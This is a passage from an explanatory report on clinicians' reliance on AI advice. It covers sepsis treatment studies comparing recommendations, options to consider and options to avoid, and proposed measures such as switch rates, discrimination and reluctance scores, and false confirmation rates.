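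The method needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, which is expensive unless the hospital already has two people read each case. It lost its advantage in some comparisons where people could barely do the task, because the tiebreaker was then little better than chance. Choosing the strongest clinicians as tiebreakers helps considerably. For the weakest third of participants, pairing them with someone from the best third gave accuracy 17 points higher than giving them AI advice.

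These results come from recombined data rather than a working clinic. A real tiebreaker would probably know that the case was disputed, and might judge it differently. The method also does not catch false confirmation, because it accepts every answer the first person and the AI agree on. In the melanoma data described earlier, both were wrong in 150 of 1,508 judgments, and no second doctor would have looked at any of them.

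### Options to consider or avoid in sepsis

When there are many possible treatments, designers also have to decide how directly the software should disagree. A list of options leaves the clinician more freedom than a single recommendation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found little support for the idea that this freedom makes a list safer when the advice is poor.

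Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. The researchers gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases, each with 14 to 16 possible combinations of these treatments. Five experts had rated every combination, and the top-rated ones counted as optimal. Each physician received one form of advice and decided one case without it for comparison.

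| Advice | Physicians' choices that were optimal | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three forms of advice was significantly better or worse than no advice. The single recommendation led to significantly better choices than advice on which options to avoid, even though following the recommendation blindly would have given poor results.

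Physicians chose the exact treatment recommended in 27% of decisions, compared with 8% without advice, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. When the recommendation was poor, they also chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with a different number of vasopressors, more often than they did without advice (39% of decisions compared with 26%), though this increase could be due to chance. These neighbouring treatments were far more often optimal than treatments further from the recommendation.

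Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a surprising recommendation made physicians think again and improve on it. One participant said they spent more time on the patient because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me". Alternatively, physicians may have moved partway towards a poor recommendation and happened to land on a better treatment. With only six cases, it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

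Poor advice did more harm in the other two forms. Physicians shifted towards treatments listed as options to consider, whether or not these were good, and some found conflicting suggestions frustrating. When the software wrongly listed good treatments as options to avoid, the share of physicians choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. A warning against a treatment can therefore be just as misleading as a recommendation, and it doesn't provide an alternative.

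### Measures that could replace the acceptance rate

An acceptance rate is a poor measure of whether people follow AI advice when they should. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this. The experiments did not share a common measure, and 20 of them used novices.

The simplest replacement is the pair of helpful and harmful switch rates used earlier. Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to separate two causes of a poor result. Let *z*(*r*) be the point on a standard normal curve with a share *r* of the area below it. Then

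discrimination = *z*(helpful switch rate) − *z*(harmful switch rate)

reluctance = −½ × [*z*(helpful switch rate) + *z*(harmful switch rate)]

Discrimination is 0 if clinicians switch equally often for right and wrong advice, and rises as they become better at telling the two apart. Reluctance is positive if they tend to keep their own answer and negative if they tend to switch. Applied to the experiments described earlier, the formulas give these values:

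| Clinicians | Discrimination | Reluctance |
|---|---|---|
| Ear specialists and residents in Seoul | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| Physicians in the melanoma counts | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Dermatologists in the 2020 web survey | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Dermatologists using the slider | −0.2 | 1.2 |

The values are rough, especially for the ear study, where the program was rarely wrong. But the groups seem to need different remedies. The dermatologists using the slider would have gained from accepting more advice of any kind, because the system was usually right when it disagreed with them. The physicians in the melanoma counts already switched freely and needed help recognising which advice to trust.

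A new design can change how readily people follow advice without helping them tell correct advice from wrong advice. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct advice 67.8% of the time with one interface and 77.4% with a richer one, but they also followed wrong advice 56.2% and 64.6% of the time, respectively. Overall, people responded correctly more often with the richer interface, but only because the AI was right in 75% of cases. With a less accurate AI, the same change could have led them to respond correctly less often.

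Each measure requires data that most hospitals do not collect routinely.

| Measure | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Helpful and harmful switch rates | The clinician's first answer, the advice, the final answer and the correct answer |
| Net corrections per hour | The same, plus time per case with and without the advice |
| Warnings resolved because clinicians saw them | Logs from clinicians who see the warnings and from others for whom the software runs silently, plus expert review of the warnings |
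| False confirmation rate | The correct answer for a sample of cases where clinician and software agreed |
| Change in the quality of a decision | Expert ratings of the decision before and after the advice |

Asking clinicians to record a first answer takes time, but software that comments on a draft already has that answer in the draft. Penda could have reviewers rate the notes as they stood before each red warning and at the end of the visit, without telling them which version came first. The ratings would show how many decisions AI Consult improved and how many it made worse, which neither Penda study reports.

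Rating decisions before and after advice also suits treatment choices better than logging accepted recommendations, because clinicians may benefit from advice they follow only partly or not at all. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), 25 physicians thought aloud while treating simulated sepsis cases. Information from an AI sometimes led them to consider alternatives or resolve contradictions in the case, effects that a log would not record.

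The correct answer is often the hardest information to obtain. In the German screening study, women had further tests only if radiologists still considered their images suspicious, so a cancer could go unnoticed if a radiologist wrongly rejected an alert. Researchers could check cancer registries a few years later for the women whose alerts were rejected. For conditions without a registry, a hospital could have experts review a random sample of cases, including some in which the clinician rejected the system's advice and some in which the two agreed.

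Patients' behaviour is a poor substitute for such a review. At Penda, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medication sought further care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received medication that reviewers judged inappropriate. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they felt they had received the medicine they needed. If an assistant persuades a clinician to withhold an unnecessary antibiotic, the patient may be more likely to go to another clinic, even though the decision was right.
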